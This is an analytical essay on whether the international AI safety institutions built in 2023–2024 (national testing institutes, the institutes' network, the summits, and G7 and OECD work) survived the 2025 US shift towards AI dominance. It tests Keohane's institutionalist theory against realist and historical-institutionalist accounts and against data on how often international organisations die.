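# The persistence of AI institutions after the United States policy shift of 2025

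## What changed in United States AI policy in 2025?

In 2023 and 2024, governments built the first public institutions for the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An "institution" here is any lasting set of rules, meetings or offices through which governments deal with an issue. The AI institutions include national offices that test AI models, a network linking those offices, and a series of international summits. They also include continuing work on AI in the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, and in the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The United States helped build most of these institutions.

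Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Over the following year his administration moved American policy away from AI safety and international rules, and towards AI dominance, adoption and national security. This policy shift is also relevant to a broader debate in international relations, where some scholars argue that institutions can outlast the interests that created them because they are harder to build than to maintain. The interests of the United States, the most important sponsor of the AI institutions, changed within weeks, while most of those institutions were still very young.

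### The institutions in January 2025

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to evaluate new risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the institute existed at President Biden's direction, to support duties that his executive order on AI had given the Commerce Department. This was a weak legal basis, because an executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies, and the next president can cancel it with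 a signature.

Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, and the United States had no part in founding it. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported that Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, promised a formal partnership between the two institutes at Bletchley.

The network was much more of an American creation. Raimondo announced it at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024) lists the ten founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the network's chair. The members had a mission statement and had completed one joint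 exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Governance, structure and meeting frequency were still on the agenda in San Francisco.

The United States had not hosted a summit, but it had used the first two to announce its own institute and then the network. *Vance, in First Foreign Speech, Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate* (New York Times, 2025) reports that the country was one of the 28 nations that promised at Bletchley to cooperate on trustworthy AI, and that the conference warned of "serious, even catastrophic harm" from the most capable models. France was to host the third summit in February 2025.

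Through the Hiroshima process, G7 governments under Japan's presidency had agreed in October 2023 on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Raimondo helped to shape both texts, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI) established by Federal Government* (2023), a post on ricegovinfo, a blog about government documents. The OECD had prepared a framework, for launch at the Paris summit, through which companies would report how they follow the code.

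The OECD's AI work is older than the rest. Its member governments adopted AI principles in 2019 with the support of the first Trump administration. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with the United States among the founding members, and it combined with the OECD's programme in 2024. Trump's first administration had therefore helped build some of the AI institutions that existed when he returned to office in 2025.

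These bodies tested models with the developers' consent, wrote voluntary guidance, and gave officials a reason to meet, but none of them could compel a company to do anything.

### From the repeal to Delhi

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as one of 78 items on a list. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) places it between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The reasons Trump gave at the top of the document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI.

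Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it United States policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, any action the advisers found to conflict with the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

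Later accounts tend to treat the two orders as one. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, dates the second order to 20 January and credits it with the repeal. In December 2025, Trump similarly cited the second order as his authority for revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The distinction matters because the repeal took one line and settled very little about the offices that had developed under Biden's order. The US institute plainly fell within the review, but Trump neither named it nor closed it, and the review allowed the Commerce Department to keep an office that it could adapt to the new goal.

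Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's AI policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as his first major policy address as vice president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he described as the theme of the summit "a couple of years ago", and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), sets out four commitments. American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States the partner of choice for other countries. The administration would resist excessive regulation, which Vance said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would also keep American AI free of ideological bias and pursue growth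 that favoured workers.

Vance argued that the firms asking most loudly for regulation are very often those that already dominate the market. When such a firm asks for a safety rule, he said, a government should check whether the rule serves the public or the firm. His examples of bad regulation were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data protection law, which is costly for small companies to comply with. He also warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

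This is a serious argument against licensing schemes and heavy compliance law, but it has much less force against the institutes, which tested models by agreement and published voluntary guidance. Vance also supported some international cooperation. He asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, and promised to work with allies to keep AI technology from hostile states. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) also records his concession that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also declined, for its own reasons.

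In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered. Science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it. The plan described a race for global dominance in AI and grouped its recommendations under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House criticised the AI frameworks produced by the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others. It said that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with a cultural agenda foreign to American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, read the phrase "codes of conduct" as an apparent jibe at the G7's code, which came out of its Hiroshima process.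 That seems right, and it shows how far the government's position had changed since November 2024, when NIST listed the Hiroshima process among the foundations of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' common approach to assessing risk.

Despite this complaint, the White House recommended that the State and Commerce Departments use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue "vigorously" for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. This required the United States to stay in those bodies. On export controls, however, the White House wanted arrangements among smaller groups of countries so that it would not depend on multilateral treaty bodies alone.

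Kratsios led the American delegation to the fourth summit, in Delhi in February 2026, where the administration's language hardened. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates, adding that the administration had said this many times. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records his objections. He argued that governance must be local because it must answer to the needs of particular peoples, and that international efforts are either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He said a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches the leading companies, as Vance had argued a year earlier, and also shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in particular for its "general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the summits' change of theme from safety to action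 to impact, but suspected that it was largely cosmetic.

At the India AI Impact Summit, Kratsios rejected global governance and offered trade instead. Partner countries could build "sovereign" AI on American chips, models and cloud services, with help from new financing programmes and a technology branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency. His offer also included an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) assigns this initiative to NIST and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office that Biden created for AI safety and that was renamed in June 2025.

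It is unclear how much Kratsios's word "totally" covers, because he did not define global governance and the United States signed the Delhi declaration, a text of voluntary commitments. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while it refuses binding rules and new international bodies. That reading fits both the Action Plan and the decision to sign. On that reading, Kratsios's words, taken strictly, apply to few of the institutions that existed in January 2025, since all were voluntary and none was a world regulator.

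### What the Action Plan kept

The stated purpose of American AI policy changed, as did officials' attitude to international rules. Under Biden, officials presented safety as a condition for enjoying the benefits of AI, and common international approaches as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Under Trump, the stated purpose was to win the AI race. Officials treated safety mostly as a pretext for regulation, and international rules as a threat to American companies or an opportunity for China.

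Much of the technical work continued. In the Action Plan, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems may pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, the most advanced ones, for these risks in partnership with their developers, and it wanted federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. Similar work had begun in November 2024, when the US institute started leading a taskforce on testing AI for national security. The taskforce had members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency, and it covered nearly the same risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, listed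 the testing section first among the plan's strong points, but cautioned that everything would depend on how agencies carried the plan out.

Standards work also survived on paper. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year, and help write standards for responding to AI failures and securing sensitive data centres. The White House also asked, as Biden's officials might have, for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on the control of AI systems, because their inner workings are "poorly understood".

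The White House also redirected some of what it kept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, was to remain, but without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. CAISI was to examine Chinese models for backdoors (hidden flaws that let an outsider in) and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan does not mention the network of institutes, which the United States had launched and chaired. It treats allies mainly as buyers of American technology and partners in export controls.

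These recommendations had no budget attached, and they are not evidence of what any office later did. They do show that the sponsor had turned against the institutions' original purpose but still wanted some of their work, which makes the case harder to interpret than a complete withdrawal would have been. If an institution was still open in December 2026, its members may have kept it because a replacement would have cost too much to build, or because the governments concerned, including the United States, had a current use for it. Survival alone does not show which explanation is right, and an office can stay open after losing its members, money, mandate, or influence on governments and companies. Which of the institutions survived, in what condition, and why?

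## Why would an institution outlast the interests that created it?

Discussions of this question usually start with a puzzle from the 1970s. After the Second World War, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main body of world trade rules. By the 1970s American economic dominance had declined, and in August 1971 the United States broke the monetary rules it had sponsored. Many scholars then believed that one dominant state supplies international order and that the order decays as that state's dominance declines, a theory called hegemonic stability. The order did weaken, but much more slowly than the theory implied.

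To explain why institutions outlast the interests that created them, the American political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) argued in *The Demand for International Regimes* that existing theory dealt only with the supply of institutions. It left out why governments want them and what they will contribute to keep them. He developed the argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane used the term "international regimes" for the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in a policy area. The word "institution" covers these as well.

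### What an institution supplies

Governments could make an agreement whenever a problem comes up, so it is not obvious why they need institutions. Keohane approached this question through a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that two parties can sometimes bargain to an efficient result with no authority above them. For example, suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, both are better off if the laundry pays it an amount between those two sums to stop.

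Coase's result holds only if the law on liability is clear, everyone has perfect information, and there are no transaction costs. None of these conditions ever holds when governments deal with one another. Keohane reasoned that if institutions would be pointless under these conditions, we can work out what institutions are for from how the real world differs from them.

Institutions do least to bind states legally, because states can always overturn an international rule. They do more to make bargaining easier. States can use a standing forum and its settled procedures for many issues, so each new issue takes less effort to handle than the last, and negotiators can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

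Information is the most important of the three in Keohane's account. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one may refuse to buy either. Likewise, a government that suspects its partner of knowing more, or of planning to break its word, will turn down a deal that would have helped both. Regular meetings, common standards, and officials who know their foreign counterparts well enough to show them confidential papers all reduce that suspicion. Standards also give governments a basis for judging one another's reputations. Keohane imagined a government that wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with an import quota that GATT forbids. It may hold back because it will soon want other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors.

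The part of the argument about information fits the AI institutions best. A government cannot easily tell how dangerous a foreign company's model is, and has some reason to doubt what the company or the company's government says. An institute that tests models by a method its counterparts know and accept can reduce that doubt, which was the purpose of the 2024 joint exercise on Llama 3.1. Reputation probably protects these institutions less than it protected GATT, since they had hardly any rules for a government to break.

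### Why keeping is easier than creating

The obstacles that make an institution useful also make it hard to build, because its founders have to negotiate without the information and procedures it will later provide. Some government must do the organising, and it will do so only if it expects a net gain. According to Keohane, governments build an institution only where separate agreements would take more effort and resources than setting up a common framework and making the same agreements within it. Common interests are necessary but often not sufficient, and it may also take a dominant state or a sudden crisis like the one that produced the International Energy Agency in the 1970s.

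Once an institution exists, governments deciding whether to keep it no longer have to count the effort of setting it up. The institution also begins to produce information, which makes it more valuable than it was as a plan. Keohane supported this argument with the economist Oliver Williamson's 1965 model of colluding firms. In the model, communication and cooperation reinforce each other, so the group tends to settle at either a high or a low level of both. Reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there. In Keohane's words, institutions are "easier to maintain than they are to create". He saw an irony in this, because there would be little point in having institutions if they took no effort to build. Governments could wait for each problem and make an agreement on the spot.

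A government has reason to keep an institution that would be expensive to replace. Past spending may have left behind something useful, such as trained staff, agreed methods and working contacts, and a government that discards these must pay to get them again if it wants them later. The spending itself is not a reason to keep the institution, because the money is gone either way and a sensible government considers only what it will pay and receive from now on. Keohane, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, accepted that such "sunk costs" have no place in a rational calculation.

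An institution can cost far more or far less to replace than it did to build. An office that was expensive to set up may be cheap to replace if it has published its methods and its former staff work nearby. Another may have cost very little because governments founded it at a moment of shared alarm, but it may be impossible to recreate that moment, however much they spend. This second case may apply to the AI institutes, since governments founded most of them in the year or so after the Bletchley summit of 2023.

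### An illustration in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a group of states can build an institution for 100, that it will cost 5 a year to run, and that the interest rate is 10%. Building it ties up money that could have earned 10 a year, so the states should go ahead only if they expect a yearly benefit above 15. With *b* for the yearly benefit, *m* for the running cost, *C* for the building cost and *r* for the interest rate, the rule for creating the institution is

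*b* > *m* + *rC*

Once the states have built it, *C* is no longer part of the decision. They should keep the institution as long as

*b* > *m*

which here means a benefit above 5. Say that they expected a benefit of 20 and built it, and that a change of policy then cuts the benefit to 8. Nobody would build the institution for 8 a year. But closing it would save 5 and lose 8, so it stays open.

With a building cost of 10 instead of 100, the states create the institution if the benefit exceeds 6 and keep it if the benefit exceeds 5. If the benefit falls from 20 to 8, this institution also survives, but the building cost isn't the reason, because at 8 the states would create it again. When the building cost is low, the fact that an institution already exists does very little to protect it.

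An AI institution's survival supports Keohane's theory only when the benefit has fallen into the range between the two thresholds, which is 5 to 15 for the expensive institution and 5 to 6 for the cheap one. Above that range, current interests alone explain the survival. Using the AI institutions as a test therefore requires asking whether the same governments would set up each surviving institution today.

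The same arithmetic explains why governments put up with institutions that none of them much likes. Suppose the existing institution is worth 8 a year and a better design would be worth 14, with the same running cost. If the new one costs 100 to build and the interest rate is 10 percent, the states would give up 10 a year in interest to gain 6, so they do better to keep the old one and try to amend it. If the new one costs only 10 to build, they would give up 1 a year for the same gain and should replace the old one. This is the reasoning behind Keohane's remark that institutions tend to "evolve rather than to die".

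A government may even have reason to keep an institution that runs at a loss. Suppose the benefit falls to 2, so that the institution loses 3 a year, but an election in four years might bring back a government that values it at 20. Keeping it open until then costs about 10 in today's money. If the old interests do return, the states avoid spending 100 on a new institution, a saving worth about 68 today. A chance of return of roughly 15% is therefore enough to justify the wait. If a new institution cost only 10 to build, the saving would be worth less than 7 today, and even a certain return would not justify the wait.

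This last step extends Keohane's argument, and it is weaker when the institution belongs to a government that has turned against it. An administration that sees no value in an office has little reason to pay for it so that its opponents can use it later. Other member governments, legislators and career officials might see a reason to keep an institution for later use, since they all expect to be around after the next election.

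The example also treats the states as a single decision-maker, but in practice each member compares its own benefit with its own share of the cost. When a large member leaves, the others pay more, and if that member supplied much of the information, they also benefit less.

### What follows for AI

Keohane's argument implies that AI institutions should come through the 2025 policy shift best, with their original purpose more or less intact, if they would be hardest to replace and supply information governments cannot get elsewhere. Institutions that are little more than a scheduled meeting should do worst. But perhaps none of the AI institutions was hard enough to create for this to matter.

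Keohane's own qualifications weaken the prediction. He took governments' desire for agreements as given, and conceded that his theory could not explain why American "internationalists" have liked international organisations while "isolationists" and "nationalists" have not. Washington's policy changed in 2025 because of a difference of this kind. American power in AI did not decline that year. The theory therefore cannot explain why the United States changed its policy, though it may still help explain what happened to the institutions afterwards.

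He also expected the postwar institutions to last because they were exceptionally well developed, with dense networks of officials in constant contact. The network of AI institutes had met only once by the time Trump returned to office, so if inertia comes from habits of communication, the network had little of it.

The network also faces a problem that Keohane described when discussing shared research. Weak states have a lot to gain from such schemes and little to contribute, so they join eagerly, but without the strong states "the enterprise as a whole will fail". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so an AI testing network without the United States would be a fairly clear example of this problem.

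Finally, Keohane expected governments to abandon an institution when they have a better alternative, unless leaving would damage their dealings elsewhere. Trade rules give other countries ways to retaliate, but Japan and Canada have no obvious way to punish the United States for neglecting a voluntary network of testing offices.

### The realist case

Keohane's theory is itself about interests. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a literature review, classifies this approach as interest-based rather than power-based. Keohane holds that institutions change what it is in a government's interest to do. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power among states with no authority above them, doubt that institutions change those interests much.

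Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, stated the realist view most bluntly. He argued that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power, so institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power in the system". His example was NATO, which he regarded as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. Realists argued that with the Soviet Union gone, NATO would have to disappear or rebuild itself around the new balance of power.

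Mearsheimer's strongest argument concerns relative gains. In Keohane's account, institutions work by reducing governments' fear of being cheated. But a government may turn down an honest deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more, because the rival could use the difference against it. Better information does not remove that fear. Mearsheimer added that Keohane's school had mostly studied trade and the environment, and had little to offer where states' interests fundamentally conflict.

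This objection has force for AI. A government that regards AI mainly as a safety problem has good reason to share what it learns from testing a model. Once it regards AI as a race for dominance, it has reason to guard the same results, and the yearly benefit of an institution for sharing them could fall below zero. The institution would then not be worth keeping, however much it cost to build. But the White House's Action Plan describes a race with China, which was not a member of the network, and American officials have less to fear from a relative gain by Britain or Japan. The objection should therefore be strongest for institutions that include China.

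In *Cave! Hic Dragones* (1982), Susan Strange attacked the whole study of regimes. She called it faddish and imprecise, and said it exaggerated what is static in world politics and focused too much on states. Krasner, in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), thought her position was probably the most common among scholars of international relations. Strange regarded what her colleagues called regimes as passing products of state strategy and power, and proposed studying instead the bargains among governments, markets and companies that settle "who-gets-what".

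That advice is useful for AI, where a handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge. A developer may want a government testing office because the tests reassure its customers, or because it prefers one friendly office in Washington to fifty hostile ones in the states. If so, the office may survive a change of president for reasons unrelated to the cost of replacing it. Vance made the same type of argument in Paris when he complained that large firms ask for safety rules to hold back their rivals.

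Keohane and Lisa Martin replied to Mearsheimer in 1995 by asking why governments would go on expanding institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism and found the institutionalist view more congenial. Whatever its merits for the 1990s, that answer does not fit the second Trump administration, which had no fondness for international institutions. If the administration kept one, it presumably had a use for it, but realists can accept that too.

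Realists should therefore expect AI institutions to follow American interests closely and with little delay. On this view, institutions that serve the new policy would keep their money and staff and take on new work. The rest would lose American support and survive only where other governments have their own reasons to keep them, and they would have little effect on American companies.

The realist prediction that an institution will disappear or reconstitute when its sponsor's aims change rules out only one outcome, that the institution carries on unchanged. The prediction is therefore weak unless the changes match the sponsor's new aims in content and timing. The distribution of power in AI was also about the same in February 2025 as in December 2024, so a theory based strictly on power would predict no change. To predict change, realists need the looser version, in which institutions reflect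 what powerful governments currently want.

Krasner, usually counted as a realist, took a position in between. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, describes his image of two tectonic plates, one for the structure of power and one for institutions. The plates match at first, but pressure builds as power shifts, and institutions hardly move until a sudden break. Krasner believed that powerful states can destroy institutions that go against their interests, but also that existing institutions have some inertia, "if only because of sunk costs and the absence of alternatives". If that is right, the survival of AI institutions up to December 2026 is weak evidence that they will last, because less than two years had passed since the policy shift and the break might not have come yet.

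### Conversion and drift

Historical institutionalists, who study how institutions develop over long periods, would be more likely than realists to expect the AI institutions to remain open, but less likely than Keohane to expect them to keep doing the same job.

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) begins with the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this assembly of hereditary landowners and had several chances to do so. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the House of Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties. Checking only whether it still existed would miss these changes in its powers, membership and role.

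Two kinds of gradual change matter most for AI, conversion and drift. In conversion, an institution keeps its organisation but is redirected to new purposes, as when a government tells an office founded for AI safety to work on national security and competitiveness. In drift, an institution loses its effect because its members leave it unchanged while the world around it changes. A code of conduct written for the AI models of 2023 will drift if nobody revises it, even if every signatory still endorses it.

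Mahoney and Thelen also disagree with Keohane about why institutions last. They write that there is "nothing automatic, self-perpetuating, or self-reinforcing" about institutions. Institutions give more to some people than to others, and those who benefit have to keep organising political support or lose what they have. The founders may have agreed to create an institution while disagreeing about its purpose. If its rules are vague, later officials can apply them in a new way without formally changing them. The term "AI safety" was vague enough to allow this. It could refer to catastrophic misuse, unreliable products or discrimination, and a new government could keep the parts it liked.

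Mahoney and Thelen tie the type of change to the institution's properties and its political setting. For AI, this suggests conversion in national offices, where one government can rewrite a loose mandate alone, and drift in the G7 and the OECD, where many governments must agree before a text can change. It also suggests checking whether the US institute had defenders. If it survived because companies, legislators or officials fought for it in 2025, that supports Mahoney and Thelen, but if it survived without defenders, Keohane's explanation looks better.

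The two accounts are partly compatible. Keohane's reason for persistence also makes conversion attractive, because a government with new aims can take over trained staff and working contacts without paying to rebuild them. But replacement cost protects the organisation, not its original purpose, so the US institute's survival is little comfort to people who cared about it because of AI safety.

### How to tell whether an institution has persisted

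Since the theories differ mainly on the condition of the institutions that survive, each case needs more than one measure. The simplest is existence, meaning whether the office, network or series of meetings still operates under any name. Membership covers which governments belong, whether they attend meetings, and how senior their delegates are. For a national office, the equivalent is the companies and agencies that work with it. Resources are money and staff, including the staff's expertise. The mandate is the official statement of the institution's tasks.

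Output and influence are closer to the subject of Keohane's argument. Output means the tests, reports, guidance and joint exercises that the institution produces. Influence means that governments or companies do something differently as a result, for example when a developer, before releasing a model, fixes a flaw that an institute found. Influence is the hardest of the six to establish, because companies rarely explain their decisions and might have fixed the flaw anyway. It also matters most, because an institution can become what scholars call a "zombie", keeping its name, members and budget while achieving next to nothing.

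Changes in an institution's mandate are better evidence for deciding between the theories than its survival. A stable mandate favours Keohane's theory, provided that the governments concerned would not found the same institution today. A new mandate that matches the sponsor's new policy fits both realism and historical institutionalism. Telling those two apart requires looking at who pushed for the change and how fast it happened.

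Renaming makes it harder to judge whether an institution has survived. Streeck and Thelen, in their *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on the political economies of rich democracies, complained that scholars tend to understate change, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that helps the existing system continue. An institutionalist who counts every renamed office as a survivor makes the same mistake, and ends up with a claim that no evidence could refute. The opposite mistake is to treat a change of name as the end of an institution.

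A reasonable test of whether a renamed institution has survived looks at its staff, legal basis, budget and tasks. It counts as the same organisation if most of the staff stay and either the legal basis or the budget carries over. Staff matter most because their skills and contacts are the hardest part to replace. If the organisation is the same and its main tasks continue, the institution has persisted. If the government has replaced those tasks with others, this is a case of conversion. If the tasks continue but a different organisation performs them, the old institution has ended and been replaced. That outcome would count against Keohane, because it would mean that the institution was not too difficult to replace.

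Networks and summits have few or no staff, so the test needs adjusting for them. The nearest equivalents are the member governments, the founding text, the organisers of the meetings, and the subjects on the agenda. These are easier to change than a payroll, so it is less certain whether a renamed network or a summit with a new theme is still the same institution.

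## How often do institutions survive the loss of a leading sponsor?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that of the 561 intergovernmental organisations states created between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. About a fifth of them ended within ten years of their founding, and half within twenty. Keohane had expected institutions to evolve more often than they die, and most scholars of international relations assumed the same for decades.

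An organisation entered her data if it had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Her broad definition of death includes 61 organisations that were replaced by a successor and 40 that merged with another body or became part of one. A change of name did not count, but the replacement of the League of Nations by the United Nations did. Without the successions and mergers, the share falls to about a fifth. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, used a different dataset, counted only organisations that ended without a successor, and found that 140 of 534 (26%) had done so. That narrower count is the better comparison for AI offices, since a government can easily rename one or fold it into another.

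Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used a proportional hazards model to estimate how much different features raise or lower an organisation's risk of ending. The model compares organisations that end at a given age with those that continue. Organisations with many members were less likely to end. European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and technical and scientific bodies were the least likely to end of any subject group. She argues that a large and varied membership spreads the risk, because a shock that drives some members away leaves others who still find the organisation useful. She concedes that the causation may run the other way, since successful organisations attract members.

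The network of AI institutes is hard to place on this scale. It had only ten founding members, though they came from five continents. Its work was technical, but part of it concerned national security, and security organisations have a poor record of survival.

### Calm decades and violent ones

The share of all organisations since 1815 that have died is of little use for a two-year forecast. A later article, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), breaks the deaths down by period and gives separate figures for organisations less than ten years old.

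| Period | Deaths per decade, all organisations | Deaths among those under ten years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | 22% | 26% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 55% |
| 1968–1978 | 8% | 15% |
| 1979–1988 | 6% | 5% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 10% |
| 1999–2016 | 6% | no figure |

Young organisations were much more likely than older ones to close during the Second World War, but only slightly more likely in the 1970s. In the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War led many older organisations to close, young ones survived at a higher rate than average. The wartime percentages are also based on small numbers, since only 62 organisations existed in 1939.

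A change of president in Washington is a smaller shock than a world war or the Great Depression. If the last third of the twentieth century is the right comparison, a young treaty organisation had a 5% to 15% risk of not surviving over about ten years, or 1% to 3% over two years if the risk is spread evenly. At the 1939–1949 rate, the worst precedent, the two-year risk would be about 14%, which still gives such an organisation roughly six chances in seven of lasting from January 2025 to December 2026.

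### Alive on paper

These datasets count an organisation as alive until it has gone ten years without a full meeting of its members, unless the members close, merge or replace it first. By that rule, an AI body that last met in early 2025 would count as alive until 2035, so neglect alone could not have made any AI body count as dead by December 2026.

The political scientist Julia Gray tried to measure whether organisations were active, as well as whether they existed. Dijkstra and Debre report that she studied international economic organisations since 1950 and found that only about half were functioning. The rest were either dead or zombies that made no progress on their mandates. The organisations in better condition tended to have secretariats that could attract able staff and make policy with some independence.

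The Arab Maghreb Union, an organisation of five North African states, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an institution has died. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, following Gray, writes that it stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead from 2007, although its secretariat is still open. Simpler cases can be misclassified too. Dijkstra and Debre found that the standard dataset lists a commission against pollution of the river Moselle as dead, although it has a working secretariat in Trier.

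Gray's result is probably the most relevant of these figures to the AI institutions, and the easiest to misuse. It shows that a count of survivors can overstate the number of working institutions by a wide margin. But it describes the condition of a group of organisations, some of them decades old, at the time she looked, so it does not mean that half of all institutions become zombies within two years.

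### What staff and investment protect

Keohane's argument implies that governments will be slow to abandon an institution in which they have invested heavily. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested this on 150 organisations. The sample consisted of organisations chosen to match the whole population by region and subject, plus the most prominent bodies. Of these organisations, 89 were still running in 2014, while 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had been absorbed by other bodies.

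Staff size made the largest difference to whether an organisation died. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff faced between about a tenth and a quarter of the risk that smaller ones did, depending on the model and the period. Only four large organisations in the sample died. Wars between members, shifts in power and falling national income had no significant effect once the model controlled for staff and design. This fits poorly with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's emphasis on outside shocks, though Debre and Dijkstra think such shocks may still matter for small organisations.

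The estimated effect of staff size on survival may be too high. Exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps are among those that failed. Debre and Dijkstra classified an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Organisations that disappear early leave fewer records, so this rule could exaggerate the link between small staffs and failure. Powerful governments also give large staffs to the organisations they care about, and their support, rather than the staff itself, may keep those organisations alive.

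The result for investment bears more directly on Keohane's argument. Debre and Dijkstra measured investment by how elaborate an organisation's structure was, for example whether it could settle disputes or enforce decisions. Elaborate organisations were much less likely to be replaced by a successor, but there was no statistically significant reduction in their likelihood of dying outright. This is the expected pattern if institutions survive because they are hard to replace, since a government that no longer wants the work doesn't need a replacement. That difficulty could therefore protect the AI institutions only if the Trump administration still wanted what they produced.

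In the companion study, Dijkstra and Debre looked at the failures. They called an organisation "major" if it had at least half the world's states as members, or strong powers, or 50 or more staff. Of the 153 major organisations, 16 (10%) had died, compared with 33% of the minor ones. None of the eleven that met all three conditions had died. After correcting the data, they raised the count of dead major organisations to 21 and examined two of them closely.

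The League of Nations and the International Refugee Organization did not survive. The League's members accepted the full cost of building a replacement because the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled in 1939, was hostile to it, and the United States had never joined. The International Refugee Organization is the closest precedent for a sponsor turning against an institution it helped create. Western governments set it up in 1946 to care for and resettle people displaced by the war in Europe. It helped 1.5 million of them, employed nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and spent about $400 million in less than five years. The United States paid more than half of that but soon began to press for the organization's closure, which came in 1952. Its large staff did not prevent this, and refugee camps in Europe were of little use for anything else.

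The precedent is imperfect because the organisation's founders meant it to be temporary. But demand for its work outlasted the sponsor's support, and part of that work continued in the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. The office began with a budget of $300,000 and no operating funds from the UN, and later grew far beyond its first mandate.

Some institutions have survived the loss of a leading sponsor. When the United States said in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's officials persuaded other governments to pay more and kept it running. An AI network with no secretariat had no officials of its own to seek replacement funding.

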